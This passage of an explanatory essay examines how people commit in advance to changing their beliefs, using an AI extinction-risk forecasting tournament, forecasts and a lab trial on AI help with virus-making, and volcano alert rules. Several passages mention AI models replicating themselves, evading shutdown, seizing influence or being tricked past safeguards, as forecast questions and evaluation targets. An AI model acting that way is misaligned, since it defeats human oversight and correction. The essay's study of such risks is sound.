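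In an example from the report, Alice puts the probability of the catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate for the catastrophe would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0080 in the first case and 0.0027 in the second, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045.

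That number is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers compared it with the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For Alice that value is 0.217, so her question is about 2% as informative as knowing the outcome. Questions near the top of the concerned group's list scored about the same.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their formula still scores the second rise almost nine times as high as the first. Comparing scores with a crystal ball's is therefore fairer to sceptics, who start with little uncertainty to remove.

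The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer an answer would bring two people:

disagreement = D(A's credence, B's credence) + D(B's credence, A's credence)

value of discrimination = disagreement now − [P(yes) × disagreement if yes + P(no) × disagreement if no]

A positive score means the two people should disagree less once they know the answer. They may also disagree about how likely a yes is, so the formula uses the square root of the product of their odds as a compromise.

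### The question that did best

The strongest crux on this second measure was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

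The researchers illustrated it with a typical pair, whom they named Blake and Yael. The disagreement scores in the last column come from the formula above.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

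Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, for a compromise of about 22%. The expected disagreement afterwards is 0.22 × 0.696 + 0.78 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is roughly 5% less than today's 0.493. In percentage points, the expected gap shrinks from 22.7 to about 21.7. (The report gives 21.48, which is 22.7 reduced by the 5.35% fall in the disagreement score.)

Even that 5% is a compromise between estimates based on Yael's and Blake's probabilities. Under Yael's probabilities, the expected gap does not shrink, because Yael expects no change on average and Blake will hardly move. Under Blake's, the gap shrinks to 20.9 points, because Blake thinks it more likely that evaluators will find nothing and that Yael will then become less worried.

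Yael and Blake would also move further apart if the finding came by 2030, and closer together only if it didn't. Yael thinks the finding is about 1.5 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and Blake thinks it is about 1.1 times as probable. On the conventional scale for likelihood ratios, both values count as "anecdotal" evidence.

### Why one answer would settle so little

Under the averaging rule, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%. The sceptics named events that would alarm them, such as two AI disasters within three years, the second much larger than the first. Those disasters would raise the median sceptic's estimate to 1.3%, but the median sceptic gave them only a 0.25% chance of happening.

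The institute suggested a more general reason, that people with a single decisive crux would already disagree less, but this doesn't follow if they also disagree about how the crux will turn out. In another example from the report, one person is 99% sure that AGI will arrive, the other is 99% sure that it won't, and both would put doom at 60% if it did. Learning whether AGI will arrive would remove about 40% of their disagreement in expectation. The real participants had no question like this because they also disagreed about what the signs would mean.

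The table gives the median answers for some of the cruxes, with the concerned group first and the sceptics second. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not be consistent with each other in the way one person's answers would be.

| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
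| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI safe | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 23.8% / 0.10% |
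| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 25% / 0.10% |

Each camp would learn most from people on its own side changing their minds. The concerned group would lower its estimate to 6% if three of the five safety researchers became much less worried, but the median sceptic would not move at all. One sceptic explained that those researchers' current views did not convince them, so a change in those views might not either. It may be reasonable to follow people whose judgement one trusts, because they have presumably learned something. But a crux like this leaves open what evidence would change those people's minds.

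The other cruxes followed from each side's main argument. Sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard and that AI would not seek power by default, so they wanted to know about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seizing influence. The concerned group thought that nobody knew how to give AI safe goals, so a solution to that problem would reassure them most, lowering their estimate to 2%. This gives the disconfirmation criterion a specific number, but the criterion is weak because a panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether the solution counted.

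The same finding can also support opposite conclusions. Some concerned participants said a positive result from METR would make them less worried, because it would show that testers could catch dangerous abilities in time. One sceptic objected that a model might pass "only barely" and that people would respond by strengthening their safeguards. A positive result would be bad news about AI but good news about testing, and participants weighed the two differently.

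Much of the dispute also lies beyond 2030. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% for the concerned participants and 30% for the sceptics, that within the next thousand years AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, including extinction and the loss of half the population.

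Better cruxes may still exist. Each group had only 11 people, so chance could also have affected the rankings. When the researchers resampled the participants at random, they found that the order of most of the sceptics' cruxes was largely noise.

### Whether events could answer it early

Reports of AI misbehaviour in 2025 or 2026 could not settle the METR question by themselves. The question's resolution rule requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation. An AI that broke into a company's computers would have met at most part of this requirement.

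The rule still leaves room for argument because it lets each evaluator set its own standard for success. One evaluator might accept that an AI can avoid being switched off if it rents space from several cloud companies and restarts whenever someone deletes a copy. Another might require the AI to break into a secure computing centre and run there undetected, which is much harder for a large model that needs specialised hardware. If evaluators disagree, a panel is to work out what most of them believe.

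Outsiders also cannot check whether any participant has changed their mind as promised. The report identifies participants only by alias, so readers cannot compare a participant's public statements with their forecasts unless that person reveals their alias. Anonymity probably made it easier to give honest numbers, but it removed the pressure of a public commitment.

### The first results from the tournament

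By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that was also the subject of a public bet. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the progress that occurred.

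| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These results are evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better. The Olympiad result alone favours them by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that overstates the strength of the evidence because advances in the same kind of AI model led to all four results.

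The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected facilities that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect rapid technical progress would have made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. Across all the questions in their own fields, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters.

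The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on the early questions were more or less worried about the long run, and found correlations close to zero. Accuracy on those questions was therefore almost no help in deciding whose views on extinction to trust.

That finding is less discouraging than it sounds, because the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, leaving little difference in skill to compare with their fears. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or trends that continued, so individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that predicted no change. Accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of who would recognise the approach of something unprecedented.

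The questions also tested only part of the warning. A gold medal shows that AI is improving quickly, but people who expect AI to remain under control can accept that without becoming much more worried. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, an earlier paper from the same line of research, noted that short-run forecasts help only if the events they predict are real precursors of the disaster. To test a warning about AI with harmful aims, a warner would have to predict something about those aims. A correct forecast of a mathematics score is mostly evidence that the warner understands how fast AI improves.

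More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Trees, panels and AI-written cruxes

The collaboration asked about one sign at a time, so it could not show how people would react to several together. A conditional tree is one way to find out. For example, someone might put a danger at 10% and say they would move to 20% after a first sign. Assuming that sign has appeared, they then choose the most informative sign to watch for next and say they would move to 30% or back to 10%, depending on whether it appears. A separate branch covers what they would watch for if the first sign never appeared.

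From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this method in interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 and then named events that could serve as indicators along the way. The method allows for signs that share a cause, but the branches multiply quickly, so three signs in a row require seven questions and five require 31.

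Asking the same people again after events have occurred would show whether they change their forecasts as their trees implied. The institute has also created the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects experts' forecasts of AI progress over time. Repeated surveys can show how much a person's forecast changes after a surprise, but checking whether it changed as much as they said it would requires a conditional forecast made beforehand.

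Researchers have also begun asking AI models to find cruxes, which would be much cheaper than eight weeks of human debate. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models recent news and 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket. For each question, the models had to write a smaller one whose answer would be known within a 30-day window. The researchers then compared the average market price in the day before each answer with the average in the day after, using the same divergence measure as the risk project.

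The best model's questions moved prices by an average of 0.016 bits, equivalent to a market at 50% shifting by about seven percentage points. Moments chosen at random scored 0.007 bits, or about five points. More capable models did better. The three that beat the random baseline have since been superseded, so newer models may find stronger cruxes. The test can also miss a question's effect on the price, because traders who see an answer coming will move the price before the answer becomes official.

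*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify in advance what their own forecasts depend on. The researchers asked models to name these cruxes, then had them make many separate forecasts of the same event and looked for the factual questions on which those forecasts differed. The two lists matched less often than they would have if the researchers had shuffled the cruxes between them at random.

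For one college basketball game, a model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed on how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier game. Missing information cannot explain the basketball results, because the models had already read every scouting report the forecasts would use.

Nobody has run the same test on the people in the AI risk debate. If they resemble the models, the cruxes they name in a discussion may not be the ones that drive their estimates. The 22 participants wrote explanations for many of their forecasts. Researchers could compare these explanations in pairs, as Reber and colleagues did with the models, and check whether the disagreements they find match the cruxes the participants named.

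## Forecasters who stated in advance how a biology trial would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked people how a particular result about AI and biology would change their estimate of the risk of a man-made epidemic. Both times the result arrived within months. Both studies were motivated by the worry that AI could help people with little training make a dangerous virus.

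### A test that AI had already passed

In July 2025, the institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people, both outright and under various assumptions about what AI could do. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

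This was close to a complete commitment. It included a measurable observation and a stated change in belief, and the institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, dates the assumed result to the first quarter of 2026. The experts must also have thought the result unlikely. By the averaging rule, someone whose estimate is 0.3% and would rise to 1.5% can give the result at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

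The median respondent expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But when the Forecasting Research Institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, it found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that o3 scored twice as well as expert virologists. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI had probably also reached a second of the 13 assumed abilities.

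Experts who gave the median answers should then have changed their forecasts to 1.5%. The institute mentions no second survey in its accounts of the study, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them did.

A later survey hints that forecasters in general did not react to the test as the first panel said it would. Some time after August 2025, the institute asked a panel of 77 nearly the same question, this time counting any human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but it should have been nearer 1.5% if forecasters had reacted that way.

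There are respectable reasons why it wasn't. The second panel had different members, some of whom may have trusted new safeguards. The first panel's median expert forecast would fall from 1.25% back to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from tricking their models and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Forecasters may also have decided, once AI had passed the test, that the test mattered less than they had thought. Such a change of mind is suspicious when it comes after the result, but a laboratory trial soon gave it some support.

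### What the forecasters expected of the novices

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had registered the primary outcome in advance as the share of each group that completed all three "core" tasks, which stand in for the main steps of making a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

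For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were in. The table shows the median prediction for the share of novices completing the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
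| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which was more optimistic than the median forecaster.

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but mostly because they overestimated how often beginners would succeed. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the whole panel's medians imply that AI would more than double it. With only 17 virologists, the gap between them and the other forecasters could also be due to chance.

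Hong and colleagues relaxed the standard for one core task after the trial had ended but before they learned which participants had used AI, and they disclosed the change. A good amendment rule would require roughly that. The change could only have raised the success rates, so the forecasts would have looked at least as far off under the original standard.

### How much the result should have counted

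The trial is weaker evidence against AI help than the two percentages suggest, because only nine people finished, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could swing a result like that. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The panel's median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the odds by about 2.7, and the trial could easily have missed an effect of that size.

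Suppose someone thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds and that it did nothing. A non-significant result has a 64% probability if AI doubled the odds and about 95% if it did nothing, so seeing one should lower their belief in the doubling only from 50% to 40%. If the alternative to no effect were a tripling instead, their belief in it should fall from 50% to 22%.

Other measures from the trial suggest a small benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They reported that they chose this analysis after seeing the data.

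### What the forecasters did with it

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That is a very small change. Parry and colleagues give the starting median for all 77 as 0.3% in their text, but say in a footnote that one of their charts shows 0.2%. So the choice of respondents may matter as much as the news did.

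Six of the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial had been most accurate lowered their risk estimate, as did 20 of the other 50, a rate of 40% in both groups. If surprise at the result had driven the changes, the less accurate forecasters should have lowered their estimates more often. Perhaps they lowered them by larger amounts, which the counts don't measure, or perhaps many people were reacting to the other forecasts.

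The panel had also said how its risk estimates would depend on the result of such a trial, but the question concerned an imagined repeat in 2026 with newer models. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. The estimate was therefore less than half as high for a 5% success rate as for 25%. In the actual trial, the median forecaster had expected 27% to succeed and learned that 5.2% did, yet the median risk estimate fell by only a third.

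It would be unfair to call this a broken promise, because the forecasts concern an outbreak in 2028, and poor results from mid-2025 models are less reassuring about 2028 than the same results from 2026 models would be. The figures are also medians, so the stated and actual changes may come from different people. A proper check would compare each person's stated change with their actual one, as Tetlock did with his hedgehogs and foxes. Parry and colleagues report medians and how many people moved in each direction, but not that comparison. The institute presumably still has the answers and could make it.

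Most of the risk may also have had little to do with novices using AI. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and trained people can cause either. Forecasters cut their estimates of novices' ability to produce a virus much more than their estimates of an outbreak, which makes sense if the trial tested only one step on one of several routes to an outbreak. The trial also could not do much to resolve the original disagreement, since the middle half of the panel's initial estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

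### Why the test and the trial disagreed

The virology test measures how well an AI answers questions written by experts. A beginner may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and that on the one task the researchers could analyse, people who used AI more did no better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

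Hands-on skill may be the barrier, and a second trial seems to support this. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested only computer-based tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate in that trial as novices with only the internet.

But part of the failure in the laboratory also came from work done at a computer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the core tasks, which began with a choice that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 members of the AI group as choosing correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had started their last attempt with a workable plan, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on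 part was therefore as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The higher figure probably overstates how well novices in general would do, because people who planned well may also have been better with their hands. Still, the models had often given wrong advice on exactly the kind of problem where their test scores would lead people to trust them.

This is relevant to choosing a precursor. Below are some of the median answers from both panels. The first panel's medians include only its experts.

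| Assumption | Panel | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches top virologists on the test | First | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | First | 1.25% |
| Half the AI group completes the core tasks in a 2026 trial | Second | 1.3% |
| A quarter of the AI group does so | Second | 0.7% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the second. A test score is a sign that AI might help people make viruses, so it seems strange to find the score more alarming than AI actually helping them. This is defensible, since an AI that good might also help trained biologists, and the difference between the medians is small. But the experts seem to have assumed that an AI that passed the test would be of great practical use to large numbers of people, which wasn't true for beginners in mid-2025.

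The trial was a better precursor because it came closer to the harm, but it was slow. Luca Righetti, one of its authors, wrote for METR (2026) that it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new frontier models came out while it ran. He suggested running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests. Similarly, someone warning of a risk could say in advance that the test score would change their credence a little and the trial result would change it more. Righetti also found the forecasts useful because, without them, people could have said afterwards that they had never expected AI to help.

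### Evidence from 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. After seeing the 2025 results, the second panel expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low. The first panel's forecast for the virology test was years too late, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and answer badly worded questions better. If everyone who started the task Rodriguez and colleagues studied had begun with a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the AI group's success rate on it would have risen from 16% to about 32%. That is a generous assumption, and the core sequence also required two other tasks.

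Trials of written plans have found larger effects from AI. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on virology plans when they had AI and 0.37 when they had only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. This is weak evidence about beginners in a laboratory, but it is relevant to people who need less help to be dangerous.

AI's judgement about laboratory work remains patchy. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria drawn from what the laboratory decided. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces another test because benchmarks built from published figures may miss the failed experiments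 and unclear images common in ordinary work. These tests may track practical skill better than the virology questions did, but neither includes novices.

No trial has yet tested the second panel's conditional answers. If a repeat with 2026 models finds that a quarter of the AI group succeeds, against about 5% without AI, the panel's median should move to 0.7%. The institute would need to ask the same people again to find out whether it does. This check may be easier with AI forecasters, because researchers can question the same model before and after the news, at least until a newer one replaces it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects weekly forecasts of biological and other risks from a group of AI models, along with estimates of how the risks would change if AI progressed faster or slower than expected.

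## Volcanic alert levels and the rules for lowering them

Many volcano observatories decide in advance which signs will make them raise an alert. Some also decide how long a volcano must stay quiet before they lower the alert, which volcanologists call a stand-down rule. Observatories can test these commitments often because dozens of volcanoes erupt every year. An evacuation saves lives but doesn't change whether the volcano erupts, so the prevention paradox doesn't arise.

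### What rising magma does

As magma, or molten rock, rises, it cracks the rock around it, causing swarms of small earthquakes, and pushes up the ground above. The pressure on the magma also falls, so gases dissolved in it bubble out. Once magma or gas is moving through open cracks, instruments may also record low-frequency earthquakes and a steady vibration called harmonic tremor.

Each sign can have a less worrying cause. Faults produce earthquakes too, and hot underground water can lift the ground or blow out steam. Volcanologists therefore look for a combination of signs that these other causes would be unlikely to produce.

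In 1991 volcanologists had to work out quickly which signs to expect at Mount Pinatubo, on the Philippine island of Luzon, which had not erupted for about 500 years. After steam explosions on 2 April, the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) and the US Geological Survey (USGS) set up instruments there. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and other members of the team, describes what they expected from each possible cause. Hot water would cause only shallow earthquakes and release very little sulphur dioxide. A fault might cause earthquakes away from the volcano, also with little sulphur dioxide. Magma could cause earthquakes at various depths, with or without much of the gas.

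On 13 May the team measured about 500 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a day, which ruled out the fault as the cause and made hot water doubtful. A low reading would have reassured them only partly, because they thought magma might be rising without releasing much gas. Six days later, a colleague abroad who had seen only early earthquake records advised that the swarm itself was "not very dangerous". The team set this advice aside because of the gas measurement.

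### The Pinatubo scale

The team introduced its alert scale on the day of that first gas reading. The scale described how restless the volcano was and how soon an eruption might come. The scientists did not promise to predict an eruption, because nobody had recorded what preceded Pinatubo's earlier ones.

| Level | Signs required | Stated meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | Background activity | No eruption in the foreseeable future |
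| 1 | Low-level earthquakes or other unrest | Magma, a fault or hot water is causing a disturbance; no eruption imminent |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with positive evidence of magma | Magma has probably intruded and could eventually erupt |
| 3 | Fairly high and increasing unrest, with many volcanic earthquakes of a shallow type, faster ground deformation, and stronger steam and gas | Eruption possible within two weeks if the trend continues |
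| 4 | Intense unrest, with harmonic tremor, many low-frequency earthquakes or both | Eruption possible within 24 hours |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress |

After activity fell to the next level down, the team would wait a week before lowering the alert from Level 4, or 72 hours before lowering it from Level 3.

The scale named its observations but left terms such as "moderate" and "intense" to the scientists' judgement. No outcome could contradict its time windows, although they looked like deadlines, because an eruption described only as possible within two weeks may not happen. Most people missed the difference between possible and certain. Journalists and residents first took Level 3 to mean an eruption in exactly two weeks and then, after the scientists explained it, a certain eruption at some point in those two weeks.

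### From Level 2 to the eruption

The scale started at Level 2, and the team raised it three times in five days.

| Date in 1991 | Level | What prompted the change | Evacuation radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 2 | Persistent earthquakes, rumbling and the April explosions | 10 km, as since April |
| 5 June | 3 | More earthquakes and ash, a sudden drop in sulphur dioxide, and a false report of new lava | 10 km |
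| 7 June | 4 | Earthquakes suggesting that magma was close to the surface | 20 km on the west side |
| 9 June | 5 | A mistaken sighting of a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot ash and gas | 20 km on all sides |
| 14 June | 5 | Large explosions, which had begun on 12 June | 30 km |
| 15 June | 5 | The main eruption | 40 km |

The written criteria for Level 3 called for stronger gas emissions, but the team raised the alert partly because sulphur dioxide had fallen. The drop came while earthquakes were increasing, which can mean that something has blocked the gas's escape and pressure is building. That made it defensible to treat both a rise and a fall as alarming, though doing so may look like the reasoning in the witch trials Spee described. The scale did not list falling gas with increasing earthquakes beforehand, so outsiders had to trust the scientists' judgement.

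When 24 hours had passed at Level 4 without an explosion, the news media complained that the prediction was wrong. On 10 June, 14,500 Americans left nearby Clark Air Base, and the mayor of the neighbouring city accused them of "causing panic". The first large explosion came two days later. Punongbayan and colleagues think the mistaken move to Level 5 helped by persuading more people to leave in time.

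More than 60,000 people had fled before the worst of the eruption. Between 200 and 300 people died, about 180 of them under roofs that collapsed when a typhoon soaked the fallen ash. The warnings had described ash mostly as a nuisance. Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that evacuation saved more than 20,000 lives, while USGS's *Remembering Mount Pinatubo 25 Years Ago* gives a figure of more than 5,000.

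Some of the warnings arrived late. Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues surveyed 234 households for *People's Response to Eruption Warning* and found that 86% had received an evacuation order. Of those households, 30% received it at least two days after officials issued it.

### Why the quiet has to last

Earthquakes sometimes die down just before an eruption. The magma may have come so close to the surface that it has no more rock to break, or it may have lost gas, thickened and briefly stalled. Punongbayan and colleagues built the waiting periods into their scale to guard against this "lull before the storm".

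A longer quiet period can be stronger evidence that a volcano will not erupt. As an invented example, suppose scientists at Level 4 give a 50% chance of an eruption. If a quiet day occurs before 30% of eruptions and in 60% of cases where the magma stops for good, a quiet day lowers their estimate only to 33%. If a quiet week occurs before 5% of eruptions and in 50% of cases where the magma stops, a quiet week lowers it to 9%.

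The 1991 rules for lowering alert levels did not cover Level 5, and Pinatubo erupted before anyone needed them. PHIVOLCS lowered the alert to Level 3 on 4 September, the day of the year's last small explosion, and to Level 2 in December.

The alert levels caused a different problem in July 1992, when lava began to pile up slowly inside the crater. This was technically an eruption, so PHIVOLCS declared Level 5 and kept it in place for months, although residents could see nothing happening. Some local officials expected a repeat of 1991 and ordered people to leave villages outside the danger zone. Punongbayan and colleagues think they probably lost some of the trust they had earned because of this episode.

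A revision in December 1992 reserved Level 5 for large explosive eruptions and replaced "2 weeks" and "24 hours" with "days to weeks" and "hours to days". It also lengthened the wait before lowering the alert from Level 3 or 4 to two weeks, and added a 12-hour wait for Level 5.

### Guadeloupe, 1976

Fifteen years before Pinatubo, scientists faced similar signs at La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. By March 1976 it was producing about 40 times as many earthquakes as normal. When the first steam explosion came on 8 July, 25,000 people fled without being ordered to. The island had a contingency plan with alert levels, but officials did not activate even the first. In August, after a public quarrel among French volcanologists, the prefect ordered about 73,000 people to leave.

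Residents stayed away for months. The volcano threw out steam and old rock in 26 explosions, but magma never reached the surface. Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues (1983), in *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)*, called the event a "still-born" magmatic eruption. Officials let residents return in December on the advice of an international committee. Explosions resumed in January, including some of the largest of the crisis, so a few quiet weeks had not meant the activity was over.

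In *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) asked experts how strongly each sign pointed to rising magma, then combined the answers using Bayes' rule. For 31 August 1976 they calculated a 50% chance of no eruption and about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption or blast. On those figures the evacuation was reasonable, even though six in ten such evacuations would turn out to be unnecessary. But the experts already knew the outcome, which may have influenced their judgements. Probabilities written down in August 1976 would have been a better defence of the evacuation, and might have limited the loss of trust in scientists that Hincks and colleagues say the quarrel caused.

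### Long Valley, 1982

Long Valley in eastern California is a large crater with the ski resort of Mammoth Lakes at its edge. The crater's centre rose 25 centimetres between 1979 and 1980, and swarms of earthquakes continued afterwards. In May 1982 the USGS issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard, the lowest of its three warning levels. Residents first heard about the notice from a newspaper, and no eruption followed.

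The scientists faced personal hostility over the warning. The Los Angeles Times article *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn't erupt in 1982* (2022) describes threatening messages in their cars and signs reading "Geologists not welcome". An estate agent told David Hill, who led the monitoring, that somebody might put a bomb in his car. The article also repeats claims that tourism plummeted, but Bernknopf, Brookshire and Thayer (1990) found in *Earthquake and volcano hazard notices* that visits had not been affected. Investment did suffer, and homeowners believed their houses had lost value.

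In January 1983 a stronger earthquake swarm brought scientists close to raising the alert. Instead, the notice lapsed when the USGS abolished the three-level system. USGS's *Appendix A. History of Volcanism in the Long Valley Region* dates this change to September 1983, while the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth* dates it to the following spring. The Times article also reports that headquarters did not consult the scientists working at Long Valley, and that a local politician had lobbied hard against the notice. The agency's director denied giving in to pressure. Earthquakes had become less frequent by 1984, so a lower alert may have been justified. But without a published rule for lowering alerts, outsiders could not tell whether the agency made the change because of volcanic activity or concern about the property market.

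The USGS's 1991 plan for Long Valley included rules for lowering alert levels. In the 2002 version, a "watch" expires 14 days after activity falls below the threshold, and a "warning", which means an eruption is likely within hours to days, drops to a watch after seven days. The thresholds are partly guesswork, because the region's last eruptions were 250 to 600 years ago and nobody recorded the signs that preceded them.

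### How often the alert comes before the eruption

*An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) examined alert levels during 194 eruptions and in the 30 days before each one. The eruptions occurred at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013.

| What the observatory did | Eruptions |
|---|---|
| Never raised the alert | 75 |
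| Raised it only after the eruption began | 76 |
| Raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | 5 |
| Raised it beforehand, but not to a high level | 28 |
| Raised it in steps to a suitably high level | 10 |

They report a hit rate of 19%, counting the last two rows as successes. The rate was about 30% for larger eruptions, which tend to give longer and stronger signs. It was 14% at volcanoes with basic monitoring and 43% at those with good monitoring, so better instruments also seemed to help. Many of the misses were small bursts of ash or steam that may have given no detectable sign.

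About 59 alerts, a third of the total, were for unrest that ended without an eruption. Observatories raised roughly 100 alerts before any eruption, so about four in ten of those were followed by one. Observatories lowered about 64 alerts without having seen an eruption, and only five of those volcanoes erupted within the next 30 days.

Winson and colleagues also give a success rate of 55%, which counts every alert without an eruption as correct. They checked reports from those episodes and found that the alerts matched the volcano's condition. This way of counting is fair if the scale is meant to describe unrest, but if it is meant to forecast eruptions, no alert can ever be counted as a false alarm.

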